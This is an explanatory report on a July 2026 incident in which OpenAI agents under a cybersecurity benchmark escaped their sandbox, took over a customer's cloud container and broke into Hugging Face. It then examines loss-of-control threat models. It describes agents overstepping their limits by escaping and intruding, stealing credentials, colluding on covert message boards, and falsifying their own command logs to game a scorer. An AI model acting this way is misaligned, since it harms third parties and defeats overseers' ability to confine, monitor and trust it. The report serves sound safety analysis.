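# The OpenAI–Hugging Face agent incident as evidence about loss of control of AI

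## What happened in the Hugging Face incident, and how is it known?

In July 2026, AI models belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models got out of the closed environment that OpenAI had built for the test, reached the internet, took over a computing environment rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. It did not yet know whose models they were, and OpenAI did not yet know that its own were responsible.

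The case has since become a reference point in the debate about loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control. Definitions differ on whether control must also be hard or impossible to regain. OpenAI itself called the events a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The term means an incident of limited harm that people take as evidence that a much worse one is possible. How much the case can prove depends first on what happened, who worked it out, and what evidence they used.

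### The test and the companies

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by running commands and using tools over many steps. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep their actions from reaching other systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing models. Agents gain many of their abilities through reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Such a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. This text, called its chain of thought, is the main evidence for why the agents in the incident did what they did.

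The benchmark was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives the agent a piece of software with a particular flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called the flag. An automated program, the scorer, decides whether the agent has passed. Before the incident, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may have no solution. OpenAI ran the benchmark on its own machines without involving the benchmark's maintainers. It also switched off the filters that stop its commercial models from hacking, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do.

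The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install the software they needed from a shared package server. Most of the escape went through this server, which ran JFrog's Artifactory software and could fetch files from the internet.

Modal rents out computing power. One of its customers was using a Modal container (a walled-off software environment on a shared machine) to run CyberGym, a benchmark that is very similar to ExploitGym and shares many of its tasks. Anyone on the internet could send requests to that container without logging in.

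### The course of events, July 7 to July 21

Agents had misused the package server before. During training runs in May, some left notes for one another on the server, and in late June agents gained administrator rights to it. Agent traffic brought the server down on July 4, and OpenAI replaced it with a rebuilt one. Some staff had seen parts of this activity, but the leaders who handled the outage did not understand what the notes meant.

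OpenAI allowed cybersecurity tests to restart on July 7. The fullest account of what the agents then did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the work of two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The earliest runs in METR's data began at around 21:00 on July 7. (All times here are in Coordinated Universal Time.)

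Three hours later, at 00:06 on July 8, an agent made the first successful contact with the internet, using the package server to reach a public page for tracking software bugs. The time comes from a table of events, mostly timed to the minute, in the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The flaw that made this possible was a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker did not yet know about it. That same day, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found that they could leave each other messages on the rebuilt package server, which gave them a new message board. Within three hours of the first post on what became the main board, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages.

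On July 9 the agents took over the Modal customer's container. One of them posted a key and instructions for it on the message board at 03:32, an agent first ran its own code there at 08:30, and by the evening two agents had a lasting session with full administrator rights. The agents could already reach the internet through the package server, but only clumsily. From the container they could run scripts, send any kind of request and get the results back, and they used it as their base for what followed. That day they also began storing files in an account at another service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", using login details that had leaked onto the public web.

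The agents turned to Hugging Face next. At about 09:40 on July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left publicly exposed, and posted them to the board. Agents spent the rest of the day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded. Other attempts failed because Hugging Face's systems correctly identified the traffic from an OpenAI server as coming from bots.

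The break-in itself began on Saturday, July 11. At 04:38 an agent used a malicious dataset to make a Hugging Face server disclose its own files, which included live credentials for the company's systems. This flaw did not let the agent run commands. Over the morning, hundreds of agents dropped other work and joined in, and at 16:07 one of them exploited a second, more serious flaw that let outsiders run code. From then on, agents could operate Hugging Face machines remotely. Before midnight they had full control of at least one production machine.

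On July 12 the agents spread through several clusters, which are groups of machines managed by a single control system. OpenAI calculated that they took less than 13 hours to get from a first command on one server process to administrator-level access across multiple clusters. They collected credentials for databases, cloud storage, internal messaging and source code, downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file, and late in the evening connected the Modal container to Hugging Face's private company network. Earlier that day, around 01:30, a large share of the agents on the message board had stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but it suspects that an outside process killed them, since none of the agents had been discussing a common deadline.

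In the first hour of July 13, the remaining agents copied private source code from Hugging Face. Later that day, Hugging Face cut off their access and had Modal lock them out of the container. The last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered took place at 14:14.

The public heard of it three days later, on July 16, through Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It described an intrusion that an "autonomous AI agent system" had driven from end to end. The model behind the system was still unknown. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the intrusion to a wider audience as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

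OpenAI discovered its link to the breach by accident. On July 19 a security alert led it to agents that were by then breaking into its own internal systems, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its intruder. This exchange, which Willison (2026) picks out as a favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, is how OpenAI learned that it was the source. OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" in a statement carried by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

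### Scale and harm

On July 27 Hugging Face published a second, much longer account, a technical timeline of the attack. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The main figures come from this timeline and the reports from OpenAI and METR.

| Measure | Count | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the main message board, July 8 to 13 | about 1,200 | METR |
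| Messages and files they posted | over 70,000 | METR |
| Agents that took part in the attack | about 700 | METR |
| Attacker actions recovered | about 17,600 | Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier |
| Production workers on which agents ran code | 41 | OpenAI |
| Private code repositories downloaded | 4 | OpenAI |
| Customer datasets accessed | 5 | Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier |

A worker here is one of the server processes that read the datasets users upload and prepare them for display. The activity varied widely from day to day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 recovered actions on July 9, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. About 44% of them took place on Saturday the 11th.

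Agents held administrator-level rights and a large collection of passwords and keys. At least one agent could have used one of these keys to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines, but nobody has reported that the agents destroyed anything there. The five customer datasets they read all had names and contents that pointed to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only other customer records they read were operational data tied to search queries. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models, datasets or applications, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

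One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and others stored data they had taken on public Hugging Face pages. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace many credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and report the incident to the police.

Hugging Face's first notice described its software supply chain (its container images and published packages) as verified clean. OpenAI later reported that on July 13 agents had altered a private Hugging Face code repository and opened a draft change to it, which led an automated test system to run some of the agents' code. Both statements can be true, because the draft was closed and never became part of any release. Dubach makes the general point in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "No unauthorized package shipped" does not mean that no write access existed.

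Modal's own platform was not compromised. The agents got into one customer's container through that customer's application, and Modal confirmed to OpenAI that the barriers between its customers had held. In a July 28 update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts, each on a different outside service. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two.

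### The models involved

METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to one unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. METR could not rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI calls the unreleased model IM1, and METR calls it HPIM. This report calls it "the internal research model". It is about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things, and only a small number of staff used it.

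METR's understanding is that the internal research model was neither built to misbehave, as some models are for study, nor a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Its training still seems to have affected its behavior. OpenAI searched for agents that had touched the main message board and gave METR the 1,196 transcripts it found, of which 1,074, or 90%, came from the internal research model. If that model supplied 95% of the roughly 700 attackers, about six in ten of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with fewer than three in ten for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are rough, and differences in when the agents started or how long they could run may explain part of the gap.

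Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. One reproduced the code-execution attack on a Hugging Face worker, and others copied private data. The model ran without the commercial version's filters, so its behavior here is weak evidence about what paying customers would see.

OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the internal research model and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it means nobody can currently test whether the model would do the same thing again in the same situation.

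### What Hugging Face and OpenAI could see

Hugging Face wrote its July 16 notice within days of ending the attack, using its own alerts and an action log of more than 17,000 events. It used AI models to analyze the log. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker, so Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. The notice correctly reported that an AI system had run the whole campaign, although nobody outside OpenAI knew about the test at the time. It did not identify the attacker or the attacker's purpose, and Hugging Face was still reviewing the effects on customers.

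The timeline of July 27 is better supported. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved part of the agents' own logs from the Modal container and matched them against its own server records. The resulting timeline covers some 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. It is the most valuable check on OpenAI's account because the data comes from the victim's machines and from a container that OpenAI did not run. It is not fully independent, however, because OpenAI contributed to the write-up. Command logs also provide little evidence of why the agents acted as they did. Hugging Face acknowledged this, describing the agent's aims as what it had been "able to infer".

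The total of 17,600 actions should count as a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs from the container and agents had other routes to its servers. The total also averages only about 25 actions for each of the 700 agents, which is very few for agents whose transcripts often run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

OpenAI had by far the most evidence about the incident, and also the strongest interest in how it was reported. Its account changed over time. The July 21 announcement described the second model as an "even more capable pre-release model", but a week later OpenAI corrected this to an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The July 21 announcement also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. That is accurate but incomplete. OpenAI's full technical report, published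 on August 26, dates the discovery to July 19, six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack and three days after it had told the public. OpenAI had presented further details at the Black Hat security conference in early August, before the report came out.

That report is the main source on how deep the intrusion went. The figures of 41 workers and four repositories come from OpenAI, and METR relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some of the technical details of what happened on Hugging Face's machines. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI's lawyers had retained it as an expert, so this was a review by a paid adviser. The most damaging parts, such as the disclosure that staff had seen warning signs in May and June, are easier to believe because OpenAI was reporting against its own interest.

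### The METR and Redwood investigation

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000, for the analysis.

The investigators worked from two sets of data. The first was a copy of the main message board, made on July 20, with 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and the reassembled entries made up over 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording all of one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought. On their first visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed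 out the weakness of this sample, OpenAI provided the larger set, selected by whether an agent had interacted with the board.

METR then checked how complete the set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many of the transcripts have small gaps, so METR could read only a bit over 90% of the activity. Few investigations of AI misbehaviour in the field have had material this rich. However, the set leaves out the tens of thousands of agents that never found the board, so METR cannot tell from it how unusual the attackers were among all the agents in the test.

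METR's review covered only part of the incident. OpenAI set the period at June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Almost everything METR read dates from July 7 or later, and it saw only one transcript from the weeks before the package server's rebuild. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the benchmark. The questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its response, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not set out to confirm it.

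OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It removed some details of how the internal research model was trained and used, and it limited verbatim quotes from the chains of thought to thirty snippets, so many of the quotations in METR's report are paraphrases. METR stated that, except in places it marked, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this worry had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their findings.

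The investigators had no access to the internal research model, which was suspected of being mainly responsible, so they could not question it. Every statement about its motives comes from text it had already generated.

The biggest weakness is probably the analysis. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so METR had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These analysis agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code under a false, harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent's summary never made clear that this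 was malicious. METR thinks the analysis may be biased towards excusing the attacking agents, and possibly also towards making them look cleverer and better organised than they were.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no case in which it lied about what it read, but was not confident of catching one. The transcripts themselves may also be unreliable. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own commands, in what look like small trials, and METR could not rule out better-hidden cases. The counts of messages and of agents that touched the board should still be robust, because they come from fairly mechanical searches. Claims about how many agents had a given motive are less certain, because they depend on one AI's interpretation of another.

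### Where the accounts differ

The sources give the same order of events, and their times for the decisive steps on July 11 match almost to the minute. They differ on several smaller points, mostly because they count different things.

The sources disagree about when OpenAI rebuilt the package server. OpenAI's technical report puts the rebuilt server online at 01:16 on July 6, and METR gives the same date. The timeline in OpenAI's post for general readers lists the rebuild under July 8. July 6 must be right, because the tests restarted on July 7 and, according to the same post, they restarted only after the rebuild. The July 8 entry says that OpenAI "has now rebuilt" the server, so it may describe work that was already finished by then.

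METR also gives two dates for the restart of the ExploitGym experiments. In its summary they start on July 8, but in its detailed chronology OpenAI launched them on July 7, with the first runs that evening. The detailed version fits OpenAI's table better, because an agent had reached the internet by 12:06 a.m. on July 8.

OpenAI dates the first entry on the new message board to 16:01 on July 8, while METR dates the founding of the main board to about 23:00. METR says the founding agent had been creating test entries for seven hours before it wrote anything meant for others to read. Those tests would have started at about 16:00, so OpenAI's entry may well be the first of them. An earlier board was in use by 17:00, according to METR, but most agents later abandoned it.

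Something similar may explain a discrepancy in timing for the Modal container. Much of Hugging Face's reconstruction comes from logs found in that container, yet it begins at 02:28 on July 9, six hours before the first code execution there in OpenAI's table. The logs also recorded answers submitted to the CyberGym test, which agents could have submitted before any of them took over the container.

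There is no such explanation for the discrepancy over the Hugging Face credentials of July 10. OpenAI counted fourteen, all valid and with write access to the site. METR, describing the same agent at the same hour, reported two. Both quote the same chain of thought, but its phrase "multiple accounts" is consistent with either number. The difference matters little, because one working credential would have been enough to upload a dataset.

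Hugging Face's July 27 summary referred throughout to "the agent", as if there had been only one, although the company's first notice had mentioned a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. METR, which could read the transcripts, found about 700 separate agents. To Hugging Face, hundreds of agents working through one rented container and sharing the same stolen keys would have looked much like a single very busy intruder. Anyone relying on Hugging Face's records alone would have missed the cooperation between agents, one of the most unusual features of the case.

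The accounts also differ on the agents' purpose. Hugging Face concluded that the agents intended to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI at first said the same. METR, which examined the chains of thought, found that most of the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer.

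## What do loss-of-control threat models predict?

The worry that people might lose control of their machines goes back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. The term "loss of control" is much newer, and the researchers and lawmakers who use it do not all mean the same thing. They also have several threat models for it, which are step-by-step accounts of how the harm could come about. Each one implies that agents will do some things and not others, so a real case can count against it.

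### How the definitions differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by an expert panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control strictly. It uses the term only for scenarios in which nobody controls a general-purpose AI system any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses that phrase.

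The 2026 definition counts it as a loss of control if people lose control of an AI system and later regain it at enormous expense. The old wording left this case open. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency planning, bases its whole scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It also distinguishes permanence from severity. A permanent loss of control would not always end in catastrophe, but it would probably leave humanity with a worse future and no way to change it.

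The European Union defines loss of control much more broadly. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, loss of control covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. That wording doesn't require the loss to last or to harm anyone. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

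Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, point out that the EU definition is broad. It may already cover present-day cases such as an AI system cheating on a test, since the user has arguably failed to "reliably direct" it. Another of their examples is a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Neither case would meet the International Report's definition, because people regained control easily. Other parts of the EU code narrow its scope, since a systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. The code also lists difficulty of reversal, but only as a contributing feature that a systemic risk need not have.

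California's law focuses on harm. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires companies that train the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. One kind of incident is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The law doesn't define loss of control, and data theft alone would not satisfy this clause. Property damage counts under a separate clause, but only if a single incident, such as a model evading its developer's control, causes a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. One clause requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI system that escaped its developer's control, hurt nobody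 and did $10 million of damage would fit the EU's wording, but California would require a report only if the system had also deceived its developer in this way.

AI companies have been slower to use the term. Of the twelve company safety frameworks that the International AI Safety Report compares, only xAI's and Naver's list loss of control by name. Version 3 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* instead describes a level of ability, which a model could reach without misbehaving. At that level, a model reasons well enough about means and ends to have "the potential to undermine human control" if Google added no further safeguards. Google called this part exploratory and set no explicit limits on acceptable risk for it. Version 3.1 tracks a level for stealth and situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as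 whether it is in a test.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the four risks that the EU code specifies: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. The version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework that the International Report compares tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities instead. A month after the attack on Hugging Face, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

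Some researchers use a graded scale instead of a single threshold. Stix and colleagues call an event a "deviation" if it causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control if it does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control if it is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also uses a graded scale, ending at Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work.

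A graded scale suits real incidents better than a yes-or-no definition. The Apollo scale is supposed to measure severity and persistence separately, but Stix and colleagues estimated both from economic cost, so the scale can't properly place an event that cost little but was very hard to stop. The evidence behind the scale is also thin. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

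### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Most of this literature concerns active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's control. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they no longer direct events. The threat models below all describe the active kind.

According to the International AI Safety Report, active loss of control requires an AI system to have the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and an opportunity to do so. The opportunity depends on how critical the systems around the AI are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do.

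One incident can therefore be strong evidence about one of these factors and weak evidence about another. A flaw in a sandbox gives agents an opportunity, but developers can fix the flaw. How the agents act after finding it is evidence about their capabilities and propensities, which are harder to change.

In February 2026 the International Report judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities needed for loss of control. It found that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and could not combine the necessary skills over long periods in real environments. It also noted that the length of task agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The attack on Hugging Face came five months after the report, so it is an early check on that judgement.

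The four threat models most relevant to this incident are autonomous replication, rogue deployment, scheming, and reward-seeking. The first two describe where uncontrolled agents end up running, and the last two describe why agents would escape control, so a single incident could fit one model from each pair.

### Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running there without human help. METR calls one threat model of this kind "rogue replication." It starts when someone steals or leaks the AI's weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up the model), or the AI copies them out itself. The copy rents or hijacks the powerful hardware it needs, and keeps running only with a steady supply of money or newly compromised machines. It makes more copies in different places so that no single owner can switch them all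 off. If the copies multiply faster than people can find and remove them, people lose control of the AI.

This threat model requires more capability than the others. An agent must be good at hacking or earning money, and it must get past cloud companies' identity checks. In the tests that the International AI Safety Report reviewed, models did not reliably pass such checks. The propensity to spread could come from the agent's own aims or from a person's instructions. The opportunity depends on access to the weights and to machines large enough to run them, which an agent working on cloud infrastructure may have but a customer-service chatbot does not.

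Clear evidence for this threat model would be a copy of the model's weights running on outside hardware without authorisation. An agent hijacking an outside computer would not be enough, because if its model still runs on the developer's servers, the developer can stop the agent by switching off the model. The threat model would look weaker if agents could reach the weights and had plenty of time but did not copy them, or if escaped copies stopped running as soon as someone cancelled the account paying for them.

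### Rogue deployment

A developer can lose control of AI agents that are still running on its own systems. A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running without their developer's authorisation, knowledge or oversight. For example, an agent with broad permissions inside an AI company might start extra agents, or redirect existing ones to a purpose that nobody approved. These agents would run on the company's computers, use its copy of the model and look like part of its ordinary work. They could then gain more access, tamper with research or prepare to copy the model's weights out of the company.

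Agents can skip the hardest steps in autonomous replication because the developer has already paid for the hardware and put the weights on it. But they have to stay hidden from the people who own every machine they use. The opportunity grows whenever staff save time by giving agents another permission.

METR examined this threat in its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states the main conclusion that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. *Landmark new METR report*, an episode by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that also covers AI risk, organizes the case under means, motive and opportunity. Part of the evidence came from a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining that he was an evil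 version of its model Claude and working out how to start a rogue deployment unnoticed. Such an exercise can reveal a company's weak points, but it is poor evidence about whether a model has a motive, because the tester was instructed to assume one.

According to 80,000 Hours, training that rewards apparent success could give an agent a motive to start a rogue deployment. An agent trying to get a better result may have a use for more computing power than its developer gave it, so a rogue deployment could begin without any larger plan.

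The clearest confirmation of the threat model would be agents that no staff member had launched, doing work nobody had assigned, especially if they survived an attempt to remove them. The case for the model would be weaker if staff quickly noticed agents attempting this, or if agents stayed within their permissions despite ample opportunity to exceed them. If staff launch an agent for one job and it spends its time on another, the run is authorised but the activity is not, and the definition leaves it unclear which matters.

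### Scheming

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer would reject. In this scenario, training gives a model a goal that its developer did not intend. The model understands its situation well enough to tell that it is being trained or tested, and it works out that the developer would retrain it after discovering the goal. It therefore behaves well while people are watching. Later, when it has more access and less supervision, it acts on the goal.

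Scheming requires long-range planning, situational awareness and deception, but not at a superhuman level. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, a 2024 forum post by a researcher who had worked on sabotage tests, considers AI of roughly human ability, far beyond the models of its time but short of superintelligence. The demanding assumption is about propensity, because the model has to keep pursuing a goal that extends well beyond its current task. Opportunity matters less at first, since a scheming model can wait for it.

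Scheming is hard to test for because a scheming model that is waiting to act looks just like a well-behaved one. Good behaviour under observation is therefore only weak evidence that a model isn't scheming. Unless supporters of the threat model can also name an observation that would count against it, it is compatible with any result and so predicts nothing.

A competent schemer should avoid exposing itself over something trivial, so conspicuous misbehaviour for a small, immediate gain is evidence against scheming, or at least against skilled scheming. Evidence for scheming would include private reasoning about an aim unrelated to the task, better behaviour when a model believes people are watching (laboratory tests have found hints of this), and above all, a model giving up a reward now to protect a goal for later.

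Deception alone does not establish that an agent has a hidden goal. The EU code and the International Report both define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. An agent can deceive in this sense just to hide a botched job or pass a test.

### Reward-seeking that turns harmful

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. Usually the result is just a useless answer with a high score, but the threat model predicts that the behavior can escalate. Through reinforcement learning, a model may come to pursue the score itself and treat the task as one way of getting it. When it cannot solve a task by the permitted means, a weak agent gives up or submits a poor answer, while a strong one looks for other ways to get the score, in the testing software, the network and eventually other people's computers. Any harm is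 a by-product of pursuing the score. If the agent expects a person or a monitoring program to mark it down for what it did, it also has a reason to hide its actions.

Developers can train this tendency into a model without meaning to. The International AI Safety Report describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. The feedback was an imperfect measure of what the researchers wanted, a problem known as goal misspecification. A model can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In one example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

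Reward-seeking is the least exotic of the four threat models because it doesn't require the agent to have a long-term plan, a secret loyalty to a goal or a view about its own future. It does require an agent with considerable skill at whatever the escalation involves, as well as hard or impossible tasks, generous time limits and weak barriers. Early evidence in the International Report suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit flaws in the feedback they receive. If so, the danger grows as models improve.

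If reward-seeking explains a case, the agents' reasoning should keep returning to the score or the scorer. The agents should take what helps with the task, ignore valuable things that do not help, and stop once they believe they have passed. Evidence against reward-seeking would include agents hoarding access that was no use for the task, continuing after their score was safe, or accepting a lower score to pursue another goal.

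Scheming and reward-seeking can produce identical behaviour for a long time. Both predict stolen credentials and falsified records. They predict different behaviour only when getting a high score conflicts with some longer-term aim, and that conflict may never arise in a given incident.

### The instrumental-convergence argument

Much of the concern about loss of control rests on an argument that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same few things. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. The argument has four premises.

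1. The AI system pursues a goal, in the sense that it chooses actions for their expected effect on that goal.
2. Some things help with almost any goal, among them staying in operation, gaining resources and access, and preventing others from changing the goal.
3. The system is capable enough to recognise this and act on it.
4. Nothing else in its goals, training or surroundings outweighs the advantage.

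If all four hold, the system will tend to resist shutdown and gather power whatever its final goal is. Nobody has to give it a separate goal of surviving, because an agent cannot finish its task if it is switched off.

An invented example shows how much depends on the fourth premise. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task with the tools it has permission to use, and a 30% chance if it first breaks into another machine. If the agent is maximizing only its chance of solving the task, it breaks in. Suppose instead that detection carries a penalty equal to the value of one solved task. Breaking in raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 20%. If training has also given the agent a strong aversion to breaking in, it may not be worthwhile even with no chance of detection.

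The main objection is that a system will not necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. Power is useful for most imaginable goals, but developers do not pick goals at random. They train models on particular tasks, which usually have an end, and reward them for following rules along the way. An agent that has to fix one piece of software by Friday would gain little from controlling a data centre after that. If the objection is right, the fourth premise is false for most real systems, and the first is doubtful because a model may act more from habit than in consistent pursuit of any goal.

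Defenders of the argument can reply that a modest goal still creates pressure when success is uncertain. An agent that might miss a Friday deadline can use more machines until then, and if the task is impossible, no amount of help will be enough. This reply works well for resources and access, but less well for lasting self-preservation, which an agent needs only if its goal extends beyond the task. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how far ahead trained agents' goals extend and whether their learned restraint persists when a task goes badly.

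The argument also makes evidence harder to interpret. If training has often rewarded agents for picking up credentials, an agent may collect them out of habit. Its behaviour would then match the prediction without the reasoning that is supposed to cause it. Only the agent's chain of thought, or its behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, could distinguish habit from reasoning.

### Predictions to check

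Some predicted behaviours distinguish these threat models much better than others. Nearly all the models predict that agents will gather access, so observing this favours none of them. Copied weights would point almost exclusively to autonomous replication. Agents going unnoticed is ambiguous evidence, because they may have hidden well or nobody may have been looking for them. None of the four models strictly requires agents to cooperate, although the EU code lists "colluding" with other AI systems among its sources of risk. The International Report found little evidence either way about cooperation.

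| Predicted behaviour | Observation that would confirm it | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing boundaries | Agents get past a technical barrier meant to confine them (a containment escape) | Autonomous replication; reward-seeking, if help lies outside the barrier |
| Going unnoticed | The developer does not learn of the activity while it is going on | Rogue deployment; scheming |
| Acquiring access and resources | Agents collect credentials, accounts or machines that nobody gave them | All four; a hidden goal is likelier if the task had no use for them |
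| Cooperating against instructions | Agents that should work separately share information or divide up work | Required by none, helpful to all |
| Deceiving people | Agents make false statements or falsify records that people rely on | Scheming; reward-seeking, if honesty would lower the score |
| Copying weights | The model runs on hardware outside the developer's control | Autonomous replication |
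| Resisting shutdown | Agents act to prevent or undo an attempt to stop them | Autonomous replication; rogue deployment; scheming; reward-seeking only until the task is over |

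## Did OpenAI lose control of its agents?

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), published three days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, treated it as settled that the company had lost control. OpenAI has been more guarded, writing in August that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents" without calling this incident one. Part of the disagreement comes from treating control as a single thing that a company either has or lacks. A company in full control of its agents can keep them inside a boundary, knows what they are doing, can stop them, and can undo what they have done. OpenAI lost some of these abilities in July and kept others.

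OpenAI is the only detailed source on the warnings it missed and on how it shut the agents down, because METR's investigation did not cover either.

### Keeping the agents inside the boundary

The agents began trying to get around their lack of internet access two months before the attack, during ordinary training. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. After working on the problem for a long time, the agent tried to make the package server fetch the files. That attempt failed, but by May 26 other agents had made the same general approach work, partly by using tips that agents had left on the server.

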